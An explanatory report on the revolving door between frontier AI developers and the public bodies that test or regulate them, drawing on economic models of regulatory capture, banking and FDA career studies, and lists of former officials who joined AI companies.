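# The revolving door and conflict-of-interest rules for regulators of frontier AI

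## What the revolving door is and why AI regulators face it

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it oversees. A move from industry into the regulator is called entry, and a move the other way is called exit. Researchers have studied both for decades, mostly in finance, medicines and defence. The same movement has now begun around frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The handful of companies that train these models, called frontier developers or "labs", employ most of the people who understand the models in detail. A public body that wants to test or regulate the models has to recruit from the labs or compete with them for the same graduates, and its own staff soon become attractive hires for the labs.

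Critics of the revolving door mostly fear regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, or one firm in it, instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry brought it about through an identifiable mechanism. A weak rule that legislators pass out of their own confusion is therefore not capture, nor is successful lobbying for a good rule. The revolving door is one of fifteen mechanisms they list, along with lobbying, donations and the funding of academics, so a count of job moves cannot by itself establish capture. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Von Knebel borrows a distinction between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture,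 which only leaves it worse off than good regulation would. The distinction matters for hiring because a regulator with a mild industry bias may still do better than one that cannot interpret test results.

A conflict of interest is narrower than capture. It exists when one official's private interest could improperly influence how they carry out a public duty. The conflict is actual when the official is already working on a matter that involves that interest, such as testing a model from a company whose shares they own. It is potential when they own the shares and work on something else but may later be assigned to that company. It is perceived when outsiders could reasonably suspect an influence that is not there, for example because the official once worked for the company but has since cut all ties. Von Knebel argues that perceived conflicts can do as much damage as real ones, since other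 parties stop dealing in good faith with a regulator they think is biased, and AI oversight depends heavily on voluntary cooperation.

### The bodies that oversee frontier AI

Few bodies that do regulatory work on frontier AI can order a developer to do anything. The main exception is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, require changes to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some American states also have binding rules. In California, large frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue them for civil penalties.

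The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and shares its findings with the rest of government, but it has no direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI was to sign voluntary testing agreements with developers and help industry write voluntary standards. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). No law obliges the labs or the rest of the federal government to act on its findings. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but when the department put export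 controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier and to have had little say in the decision, according to Transformer.

The US centre also shows that a regulator can lose independence through pressure from within government. Administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Two former officials told the Associated Press for *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials will move there. Conflict-of-interest rules for individual staff do not address this kind of pressure. Ending publication also makes the revolving door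 harder to monitor, because outsiders need the assessments to compare the centre's conclusions about a company with where the evaluators worked before and afterwards.

Private evaluators also do part of the work. In September 2026, leading developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House and agreed to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what these firms see and can drop them altogether. Such an evaluator has a reason to keep the client happy even if none of its staff ever worked for a lab. Wei and colleagues call the result private regulator capture, and one of their interviewees had already noticed auditors and company staff attending the same policy events.

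### How a move can do harm

An official who hopes for a job in industry may go easy on possible employers, even without an offer, by guessing what a future employer would like. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry during their last year in office. He also cites studies in which firms preferred to hire officials who had been tougher than average, which would give an ambitious official the opposite incentive. Which incentive applies depends on whether the firm wants a sympathetic official or an expert.

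Officials who come from industry can favour a former employer out of loyalty, without any bargain and often without realising it. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about finance, described cultural capture, in which officials lean towards people they see as their own kind, know socially, or regard as having higher status. Wei and colleagues asked experts about all three. Seven worried about status, meaning that regulators might defer to technical brilliance or a famous chief executive. None of the experts suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak had described in finance. But the interviews took place in January and February 2024, when the public AI institutes were a few months old, so such an identity had had little time to form.

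Officials who leave take information with them. A former evaluator knows how the regulator tests, which results alarm it, and what rival developers disclosed in confidence, while a former policymaker knows whom to call. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official and a critic of the technology industry, who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted it. Another interviewee recalled that the top aide to US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. These accounts don't prove that the connections produced the outcomes, but they show what a company might expect to gain from a former official.

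The last channel is a financial stake the official still has in a firm. An official who keeps shares in a lab, or unvested equity (shares or options the employer has promised but the employee has not yet earned), stands to gain or lose money from their own decisions, regardless of how they feel about their old colleagues. This is the easiest of the four harms to detect because financial holdings, unlike loyalty, leave a record.

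### What a regulator gains

The most obvious gain from the revolving door is technical knowledge. Discussions of capture rarely cover the harm done when regulators lack it. One interviewee, discussing racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook, told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had broken long-standing rules for up to ten years because enforcement staff did not understand what was happening. The industry benefited from the officials' ignorance as it would have from capturing them.

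A regulator who knows how the labs work can also check their claims. In nine of the 17 interviews, experts named information management, the selective release or withholding of facts, as an important way AI companies exert influence. Someone who has trained and tested models at a lab knows which records exist and which results a company would prefer to leave out. Testing models also takes skill. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that a test of an AI agent booking a flight can miss a serious mistake if it checks only whether the booking went through, and that the evaluator has to go through every step the agent took.

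This benefit is not always distinguishable from the harm. Companies have helped to pay for technical posts in government, and one of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues said that congressional offices with more technical expertise were less likely to favor the "most extreme" forms of regulation. The technical staff may have talked their colleagues out of unworkable rules, or they may have brought the industry's preferences with them. Much of the evidence on the revolving door is ambiguous in the same way.

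Allowing staff to move between government and industry also helps regulators recruit. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that people able to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He didn't say how much more, and comparing salaries alone would understate the gap because labs pay partly in shares, which a public body can't offer.

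Current budgets leave little room to close the gap. Congress gave the US centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Associated Press puts that at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, while Transformer reports that the UK has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding ratios probably differ because Transformer also counts this year's share of a $10 million loan, which brings the US total to about $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would provide $20 million a year, told the same hearing that the centre really needed closer to $100 million.

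Kratsios's own answer was to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". This is a revolving door by design, because recruits serve for a limited time and then return to better-paid work. Von Knebel warns that restrictions on later employment can deter such recruits. This concern is greatest where public salaries are furthest below private ones.

### How frontier AI differs from banking and medicines

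Most of what researchers know about the revolving door comes from industries with many employers. A bank examiner who leaves government can choose among hundreds of banks and may join one they never inspected. Press reports name five developers that the US centre has had testing relationships with: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. An evaluator who wants to stay in frontier work will therefore quite likely join a company whose models they have tested. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that the situation resembled nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were few credible experts who had no industry ties and would not want an industry job later.

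Pay is a second difference, though only in degree. Banks and drug companies also pay senior people partly in shares, but an official can quickly sell shares in a listed company. A former employee of an unlisted lab may be unable to sell their shares when the public job begins, and much of their promised equity may not have vested. Giving up that equity can cost them more than years of public salary.

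Knowledge of frontier AI also goes out of date quickly. Long waiting periods before joining a regulator therefore have a serious drawback, because an expert who spends a year away from the labs arrives with outdated knowledge. The secrets that officials take with them when they leave lose their value just as fast, so a short wait after leaving may protect more than it would in banking.

Frontier AI also has few competitors. If a medicines regulator delays one company's drug, competitors in that disease area may benefit, but most of the industry will be largely unaffected. If a government holds back one lab's model, the few other labs can pick up its customers at once. A former employee with shares in one lab can therefore profit from a public post either by being lenient towards that lab or by being strict with the others, and a watchdog that looks only for leniency will miss the second.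 Officials can also come under suspicion because of the lab they used to work for. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the US centre. Both Transformer and Hindustan Times link the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

### The dispute, and three tools

Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, a column for the news site Semafor, presented opposing views on industry's role in AI regulation. Jeff Hauser, who directs the Revolving Door Project, an American group that tracks corporate ties in government, argued that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw a larger danger in governments' lack of expertise. He said they are so far behind that they often do not know what to ask,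 and that rules written in that state would fail or do harm. Nathan Leamer agreed more strongly, saying that keeping industry out produces "ignorant policy". Leamer runs a group affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, so his side has an interest in this view.

Hauser and Chilukuri are closer than the format suggests. Hauser wants government to collect as much information from companies as it can. Chilukuri blames "revolving door political culture" for destroying the trust that cooperation needs. Both were talking about corporate influence on legislation, and neither said whether a regulator should hire a lab's former engineers. They leave open whether a public body can get the knowledge through reporting duties and its own tests, or whether it needs people who learned it inside a lab. Hauser's position is hard to sustain if no one at the regulator can interpret what the companies hand over.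 Chilukuri's position is incomplete without an explanation of what keeps the new experts working for the public.

Some of the specialists Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the revolving door was not yet a major problem in AI policy. Others expected it to grow once binding rules existed, and one predicted it would reach the scale seen in the defence sector. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI already amounted to regulatory capture. The sample was small and mainly from the United States, and it included no one then employed at a developer of general-purpose models.

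Governments mainly use three tools to keep the expertise and limit the harm. A cooling-off period is a fixed time after leaving a post during which certain jobs, contacts or tasks are off limits. It is called garden leave if the person is still paid. It weakens the hope of an immediate reward and gives inside information time to become outdated, but makes recruitment somewhat harder. Divestment means selling or giving up a financial interest that conflicts with a public duty. It doesn't affect friendships or habits of thought. Recusal means standing aside from a decision because of a personal interest or tie, so the regulator loses the person's knowledge on the matters they know best. Because there are five main developers to oversee, an evaluator who stands aside from one of them gives up a large part of the job. If the regulator cannot spare the person, it may grant a waiver, which is official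 permission to take part despite the conflict.

All three depend on someone who can recognise a conflict. One expert told Wei and colleagues that government conflict-of-interest reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices often did not know the companies or the kinds of jobs people held in them.

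## What economic theory predicts about officials with industry prospects

Economists have two rival accounts of how officials behave when they may later work for the industry they oversee. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, a study of financial firms that hired former officials, calls them "quid pro quo" and "regulatory schooling". Under quid pro quo, an official goes easy on a firm in exchange for a job later. Under regulatory schooling, officials build expertise through demanding regulation because industry later pays for that expertise.

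Schooling isn't always good for the public either. According to a PBS account of research on bank regulators, officials who hope for bank jobs have a reason to make rules more complicated, because banks want people who understand complicated rules. These officials can be strict and hard-working and still make regulation worse.

### A simple model

Suppose an official chooses how tough to be, *e*, on a scale from 0 to 10. The chance of an industry job is *p*(*e*), which may rise or fall with toughness. *W* is the value of that job over and above the official's best alternative. *c*(*e*) is the personal cost of the chosen toughness. The official chooses the *e* that maximises

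*p*(*e*)*W* − *c*(*e*).

The official does best where a little more toughness raises the expected value of an industry job by as much as it raises *c*(*e*), so *p*′(*e*)*W* = *c*′(*e*), where the prime means the change per extra point of *e*. Being too soft also hurts professional pride and causes trouble with superiors, so let *c*(*e*) be lowest at 5. An official with no industry prospects then chooses 5. If *p*′(*e*) is positive, the official goes above 5 and the revolving door strengthens enforcement; if it is negative, the official goes below 5 and the revolving door weakens it. A larger *W* moves the official further in the same direction.

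Some invented numbers show how the sign can change. Suppose *W* is $1 million and *c*(*e*) is $25,000 × (*e* − 5)². The official's chosen toughness then rises by 0.2 for each percentage point that an extra point of toughness adds to the chance of a job. At a toughness of 5, the official has a 60% chance of an industry job, spread equally over all the firms. One more point of toughness makes an inspected firm 20% less likely to hire the official, because the firm resents the treatment, but makes every other firm 5% more likely to, because those firms notice a skilled inspector.

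With 30 banks, each accounts for 2 percentage points of the 60. An official who inspects one of them loses 0.4 points there and gains 0.1 at each of the other 29, a net gain of 2.5, and chooses a toughness of 5.5. With three labs, each accounts for 20 points. An evaluator who tests one lab loses 4 points there and gains 1 at each of the other two, a net loss of 2, and chooses 4.6. An evaluator who tests all three loses 12 points and chooses 2.6. Staff at a public AI institute are closest to this last case, since they may test every lab that could employ them.

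These results depend on the labs being less likely to hire an evaluator who was tough on them. If they instead want the best tester, and each extra point of toughness makes all three 5% more likely to hire, the evaluator chooses a toughness of 5.6. Having few potential employers therefore makes each firm's attitude to strict officials matter much more, but it is not harmful in itself.

A permanent ban on industry jobs sets *W* to zero and returns every official to 5, which is a large improvement for the evaluator at 2.6 and a small loss for the bank inspector at 5.5. Higher public pay is less reliable. Brezis and Weiss (1997), who treat a well-paid later job as an implicit bribe, point out that regulators receive their salary whatever they decide, so it cannot change their decisions. That holds for an official who must leave at the end of a term, but a higher salary reduces *W* for one who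 could stay, because it makes leaving less attractive.

### How a firm can make an unwritten promise

Formal models of capture often have three parties: a government that sets policy, an official who collects information for it, and a firm that wants some of that information hidden. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the field, uses this set-up to explain how firms gain influence. The government relies on the official because it can't observe the firm directly, and the firm will pay the official up to what silence is worth to it. Starting with Jean Tirole in 1986, economists have shown that the government can respond by paying officials for evidence that hurts the firm. This bonus has to compete with what the firm would offer, so it becomes expensive when the firm has a lot at stake.

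Many of these models assume that the firm and the official can enforce their secret deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, asked what would make an official believe a promise that no court would uphold. In their model, a firm repeatedly seeks approval for a product worth *G* to it. The product is unsafe with probability *q*, in which case it causes damage *D*. They assume that *D* > *G* > *qD*, so the government should block a product it knows to be unsafe but approve one it knows nothing about. An expert who finds a danger and hides it therefore gets the product approved. If *G* is 10, *q* is 0.2 and *D* is 30, approving everything produces an average net benefit of 4. Blocking every unsafe product would produce 8, so hiding dangers can deprive the public of half the net benefit that regulation could achieve.

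The expert does the favour first, and the firm could then refuse to hire them. It keeps its promise of a job only if later experts are watching and their future favours are worth more than the salary. De Chiara and Schwarz find that the promise can be credible only if the firm deals with the agency repeatedly and cares enough about the future. Hiring works better than bribery because it is public. The next expert can see that a lenient predecessor got a job, while the firm can claim that it wanted the person's skills. Nobody has to propose a deal, so whistleblower protections and other anti-bribery measures have little to uncover.

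Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Labs return to the same evaluators with each major model, and the field is small enough that people notice who hires whom. But a lab racing to release its next model before a rival may put little value on its reputation among evaluators several years from now.

De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a conditional ban to a complete one. Under a conditional ban, an expert may join the firm afterwards only if they reported damaging evidence. This removes the reward for hiding evidence and still lets some experts take their knowledge to industry. It also penalises an honest expert who examined a safe product and had nothing to report. De Chiara and Schwarz add that a firm that can influence how safe its product is may invest too little in safety, because it can hire experts only if they report damaging evidence. This objection applies directly to AI developers,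 who have a great deal of influence over the safety of their models.

### Two arguments for leaving the door open

*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) gives reasons why a government might accept both the revolving door and some collusion. Skills that officials acquire to impress industry can also make them better regulators. Officials may also regulate more aggressively to show firms how capable they are, because a firm cannot tell whether a lenient inspector chose to be lenient or missed the problem.

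Che argues that an official who can sell their silence searches harder for violations, because they need something to be silent about. When an attempted deal fails, the government may receive evidence that a less motivated official would not have found. Suppose an honest official finds 30 of every 100 violations, while one who hopes for a deal finds 80. If half of the deals fail and the official then reports the violations, the government learns of 40. If only a quarter fail, it learns of 20, fewer than the honest official would have reported. The best policy therefore depends on how often deals succeed, and preventing all collusion could do more harm than good by reducing officials' effort.

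This is a weak argument for tolerating collusion over dangerous AI models because it depends on treating all violations as equally serious. A regulator that learns of more minor faults may still be worse off if collusion succeeds in the most serious cases. De Chiara and Schwarz also note that the official and firm in Che's model meet only once, so the model leaves out the reputation that a firm builds by hiring one lenient official after another.

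*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant 1995) examines trust between a public utility and its regulator. A power company that builds a plant cannot get its money back if the regulator later sets prices too low, and a company that expects this will not build. Repeated dealings can solve the problem, because each side can punish the other for breaking its word. But if the manager and the regulator both leave on the same known date, neither has anything to lose by breaking its word at the end, so cooperation can break down earlier as well. Salant found that investment incentives are minimal when terms end together, but that staggered terms combined with a revolving door can improve the industry's performance if each side responds to what happened before.

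Regulators don't set AI labs' prices, but labs do have to decide how much confidential information to share with evaluators. An evaluator who might later work in the industry has a reason to protect a lab's secrets, but the same prospect could make them reluctant to publish a finding that embarrasses the lab. Salant's result is about getting companies to invest, and a regulator who must sometimes stop a company from going ahead needs more than good relations with it.

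### Capture without a job offer

All of these models apply only to officials who want something from industry. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, explained how an industry can win over officials who want nothing from it. He studied American banking before 2008, when several agencies relaxed rules on banks. Many of the officials could honestly have believed that freer markets would help the public, and Kwak asked why they found that view so convincing when others disputed it.

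His answer was cultural capture, in which group identity, status and social ties influence regulators. He supports each of the three with research from psychology and economics. Swiss army trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than outsiders, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. Players in a bargaining game offered more money to people who had received a star, supposedly for their performance on a trivia quiz. Supermarket cashiers adjusted their pace to match colleagues who could see them working, but only if they often shared shifts. None of these studies involved regulators, so they show that the tendencies exist but not how much they influence regulation.

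The revolving door strengthens all three. When people routinely leave an agency for the banks, Kwak argues, regulators and bankers are in effect the same people at different stages of their careers. This affects even officials who never intend to leave, because their friends and former colleagues now work at the banks. In 2010 a bank executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's existing regulator, whom he took for a member of the new consumer protection bureau. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

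Cultural capture can also make officials more comfortable acting in their own interest. An official who has come to believe in free markets can help banks and improve their own job prospects with a clear conscience, while one who thinks that banks harm consumers will feel uncomfortable about helping them. Kwak thinks this makes cultural capture harder to reverse than bribery. A corrupt official would accept a better offer from the other side, but one who shares the industry's outlook doesn't realize that they are doing favors that could be bought.

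Kwak expects the effect to be strongest where the issues are technically complex, the industry has high status and an attractive social purpose, and officials and company staff resemble and know each other. Frontier AI has most of these features. He contrasts finance with environmental regulation, where recruits often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. Someone who joins an AI institute because they worry about dangerous models may have similar protection against the effect, but it will be weaker if they believe their friends at a particular lab share the same mission.

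The theory's main weakness is that it is very hard to test. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a blog post about the chapter, Kwak wrote that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology. He accepts that academic economics, think tanks and elected politicians also spread the case for deregulation, and that social pressure existed long before deregulation. According to ProMarket's *Regulatory Capture*, Nicholas Short, Sophie Hill and Jacob Brown have since studied a related "ideological capture", which can affect antitrust policy without lobbying.

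### Telling the theories apart

A decision that pleases industry is consistent with all of these theories, but it can also occur without capture. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex policy areas, where regulators who serve the public can still appear to favour industry because they need its information. Looking at when an official is lenient, and to whom, is a better way to tell these explanations apart.

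| Theory | Entry from industry | Exit to industry | Timing before departure | Future employer against other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of favours | Little effect, unless the official hopes to go back | Firms hire lenient officials | Leniency increases as the move approaches | Future employer gets easier treatment |
| Schooling hypothesis | Recruits bring skill and can be demanding from the start | Firms hire skilled and demanding officials | Effort stays high or increases | No favour for the future employer |
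| Cultural capture | Recruits favour industry from the start, especially former colleagues | Officials favour industry whether or not they leave | No sudden change, but slow drift with contact | Favour goes to firms the official knows or admires |

These patterns can overlap. If a whole industry habitually rewarded leniency, an official would have a reason to go easy on every firm. In Che's model, the official searches hard and hides some of what they find. Dal Bó wrote in 2006 that "empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of regulatory capture is scarce". Moss and Carpenter later judged that this was still broadly true but becoming less so, and De Chiara and Schwarz cite studies that support each of the two economic accounts.

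### What the models leave out

In the payoff model, an official is rewarded only if a firm hires them, but an official who owns shares can profit without being hired. An official who keeps $5 million of shares in a lab gains $100,000 from a decision that raises the share price by 2%. With the cost figures used above, that is enough to cover the cost of moving from a toughness of 5 to 3. The schooling effect does not offset this incentive, because a favourable decision raises the value of the shares however little skill went into it.

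Both models also leave out rivalry between firms. The payoff model has a single level of toughness for all firms, and De Chiara and Schwarz's model has only one firm. An official with a stake in one of three labs could be two points softer on that lab and one point harder on each of the others. The official's average toughness would not change, so a study that measured only the average would not detect the unequal treatment.

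The payoff model also begins with an official who is already in the job, so it leaves out the recruits a ban would deter and the cost of replacing them. De Chiara and Schwarz point out that people may accept a lower public salary because they expect to earn more in industry later, and a ban removes that saving for the government.

Finally, officials rarely decide alone. Moss and Carpenter cite research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer on the American mine safety regulator, where political appointees measurably affected the agency's actions beyond the influence of the industry. A change of leadership could likewise make an AI agency more lenient, even if none of its evaluators wanted a job at a lab.

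## Career records: how many officials move, and where

The simplest way to study the revolving door is to find out where officials worked next and count how many joined the industry they had overseen. A good count can show how common such moves are, when they happen and which officials make them. It provides only indirect evidence about the rival theories, because career records don't include the decisions officials made.

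### Bank regulators in the United States

The largest of these counts, *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), covers American banking. It uses CVs from a professional networking site to follow the careers of 34,064 people year by year from 1988 to 2013. All of them had worked at some point for the Federal Reserve, one of three other federal agencies or a state banking department. The comparison group is an equally large sample of people who had worked for the same firms but never for a regulator.

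Until the mid-2000s, about 3% of the people in the sample moved from the private sector to a regulator each year. Outside recessions, between 3% and 3.5% moved the other way. Excluding students and people without work, moves in both directions totaled about 9% a year over the whole period. About 20% of the comparison group changed jobs each year, so bank regulators were a fairly stable workforce.

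The share of serving staff who left in a given year must have been higher than 3%, because the sample follows people through their whole careers and includes some who had not yet joined a regulator that year and others who had already left. If half the sample was serving in a particular year, for example, 3% of the sample would be 6% of the staff. The data also include every exit to the private sector, whether to a bank the person had inspected or to a software company, and cover people who never inspected a bank.

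Much of the movement followed the economy, with officials leaving more often in good times than in bad. In the years before the financial crisis, exits fell by about 1.35 percentage points around a recession, while entries rose by only about 0.15 points. Entry became more important after 2007, when regulators needed more staff to enforce new rules. Frontier developers have been hiring through a long boom, so this evidence suggests that a public AI institute should expect to lose many officials, however strict or lenient those officials are.

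Regulators' staff with a master's degree, a doctorate or a law degree also stayed about two years less than their colleagues, a large difference given that the median stay was six years. Stays became shorter for everyone. About 88% of those who joined in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only about 64% of those who joined two decades later did. AI institutes recruit mainly from the highly educated group, so they probably have even more trouble keeping staff.

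### Do officials leave when enforcement is strict?

Lucca and colleagues then compared these moves with enforcement. For each federal agency, state and year, they counted the most severe public actions against banks, such as orders to stop a practice, restrictions on banks with too little capital, and the withdrawal of deposit insurance. They reasoned that if officials were going easy on banks in exchange for jobs, fewer should leave for the private sector when enforcement was intense. Under the schooling hypothesis, people should join regulators in strict periods to learn the rules, and more should leave then or soon afterwards, because that is when banks will pay most for knowledge of the rules.

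They found more movement in both directions when enforcement was intense. The pattern held when they compared states and agencies within the same year, so national recessions alone did not explain it. They concluded that the evidence was broadly consistent with schooling and inconsistent with an exchange of favours.

The case for schooling is weaker than this suggests. Enforcement was linked about six times as strongly to entry as to exit. But an agency with many troubled banks has to hire more people whatever its staff hope to do later, so the additional entries are little evidence of motives. The argument against an exchange of favours depends on the exits, where the effect was small.

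The data describe whole agencies, so even the recorded exits could include some that were rewards for favours. Suppose 100 examiners work in one state and five of them go easy on a particular bank in the hope of a job there. Several other banks then get into trouble, and the remaining 95 examiners issue a record number of orders. Eight people leave that year, including three of the five lenient examiners, who join the bank they favoured. Enforcement and exits have both risen, as the schooling hypothesis predicts, although three of the eight exits were rewards for leniency.

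Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve" and say it cannot rule out distortions at a more detailed level. They also had no direct measure of how complicated the rules were, so they could not tell whether officials had made them more complicated than necessary. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that most of the people leaving American bank regulators were being rewarded for lax enforcement. If they had been, exits should have fallen when and where enforcement was strictest.

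### Drug reviewers in the United States

Research on drug regulators uses much smaller samples but tracks people whose duties are known. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* describes how they used LinkedIn, a database of medical papers and other public sources to trace 55 reviewers of drugs for cancer and blood diseases who had worked there between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry.

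That result can be reported as 58% of leavers or as 27% of all reviewers. Neither is a yearly rate, but 27% over ten years is about 3% a year. That still can't be compared directly with the banking figure, because Bien and Prasad counted only moves to the regulated industry and included consulting.

The true number may be higher. The Hospitalist reported that Bien and Prasad could not find later jobs for all the reviewers. But public profiles can bias a count upwards, since someone who has moved to a company probably has more reason to update a profile than someone who has retired.

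The choice of specialty matters more. Kaestner and Prasad (2017), in *The availability of jobs in the biopharmaceutical industry*, found that industry jobs were 45 times more available in cancer medicine than in medical specialties generally. Cancer reviewers had unusually good prospects outside government, and Business Insider cautioned that the results for them might not represent the whole agency. This sample may be more informative about frontier AI than a representative one, since evaluators of AI models also have skills that industry badly wants.

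Bien and Prasad found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*. Prasad was concerned about how the prospect of an industry job affects reviewers before they leave the agency. He said it "may make you more likely to want to be agreeable". In their letter, quoted in Mezher (2016), *FDA and the Public Interest*, the two doctors said only that the moves raise questions about whether regulators always act in the public interest.

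Later writers have claimed more than Bien and Prasad found. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a review of industry influence on health research, cites the 15 reviewers and adds that such moves bias FDA staff by leading them to expect future employment. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but Bien and Prasad did not measure bias. They did not compare the decisions of reviewers who left with those of reviewers who stayed, or check whether reviewers had favored the companies that later hired them.

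*The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the British body that judges whether medicines are worth their cost, handles the same kind of evidence better. It notes that the health secretary of 2010–2012 later became an adviser to the drug company Roche, and it examines other senior people. But it treats such moves as a sign of how likely capture is across a whole system and warns against concluding that any individual served industry, so it leaves most of the people unnamed.

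### Lists of officials who joined AI companies

The best-known list for AI is *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. As of 3 August 2026, it listed 98 former senior officials at AI companies. The group searched for people from the Biden administration who now worked for an AI company or sat on its board, and checked their histories against professional biographies and government records.

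Nine days later the total had passed 100. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 22 former officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. It listed three at Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, although the accompanying text mentions only two. More than half of the people on the list therefore worked elsewhere. The group's definition of the AI industry includes chip makers, lobbyists, consultancies and investors in AI start-ups, so the total is a poor guide to how many joined frontier developers.

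It is even less informative about regulators, because the group does not describe anyone it names in the newsletter as having tested a company's models or enforced a rule against a company. OpenAI hired two people from the Commerce Department office that subsidised American chip factories, and a former defence official now runs its national security partnerships with the government. A former Homeland Security official who helped set up that department's first AI task force handles Anthropic's public sector work with civilian agencies. All nine of Meta's recruits came from the State Department or the White House. The former officials' contacts may well still be useful to the companies.

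The list also covers only officials who served under Biden, because the Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior posts. It omits moves from Trump's administrations, although some are just as prominent. Dean Ball, who helped shape the second Trump administration's early AI policy, joined OpenAI to lead a team working on its policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). A reader who saw only the list could conclude that AI companies recruit mainly from one party.

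The list is still useful because the names and employers are public, people can check them, and the Revolving Door Project invites corrections. It shows that at least a hundred senior officials from one administration moved into a broadly defined AI industry within about nineteen months of leaving power. It doesn't show whether that is a lot. The search began with people already at AI companies, so it gives no share of all departing officials and no figure for how many went to banks, law firms or universities instead. The group acknowledges that some career officials may have left because the new administration was cutting the civil service. AI companies were among the few employers expanding quickly at the time.

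Companies also hire former officials for reasons that have little to do with regulation. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* describes AI firms recruiting former intelligence officers to protect them from espionage, mostly at salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024, and Anthropic appointed a former deputy director of the CIA to an advisory council. A count of former officials at AI companies includes both former spies who search for stolen trade secrets and former policymakers who lobby Congress, although the two groups pose quite different risks to regulation.

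### Moves between AI institutes and the labs

Job moves by the people who test models matter most for oversight, but nobody seems to have published a systematic dataset of them. The evidence consists of individual cases, which are hard to classify.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, according to Raj (2026) in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, and later became a technology adviser to the US government. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a member of its nonprofit board, with a seat on the committee that oversees safety. Raj still described him as a government adviser after the appointment, so it is unclear whether a count of career moves should record an exit from government or two roles at once.

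The direction of a move also does not show whose interests it serves. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A former official who joins a lab to press for stricter safety may strengthen oversight, and one who joins to weaken a bill may do the opposite, but their career records would look the same. Christiano's statement does not prove that his presence makes OpenAI safer either, since having a respected critic on the board also helps a company's reputation.

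Lucca and colleagues recorded each person's position once a year. That is adequate for bank examiners who typically stay for six years, but it could miss very short appointments, such as Collin Burns's four days in charge of the US centre. An AI dataset would therefore need exact dates. It would also need to record which labs each person had tested, because moving to one of those labs carries a different risk from moving to a company the institute has never dealt with.

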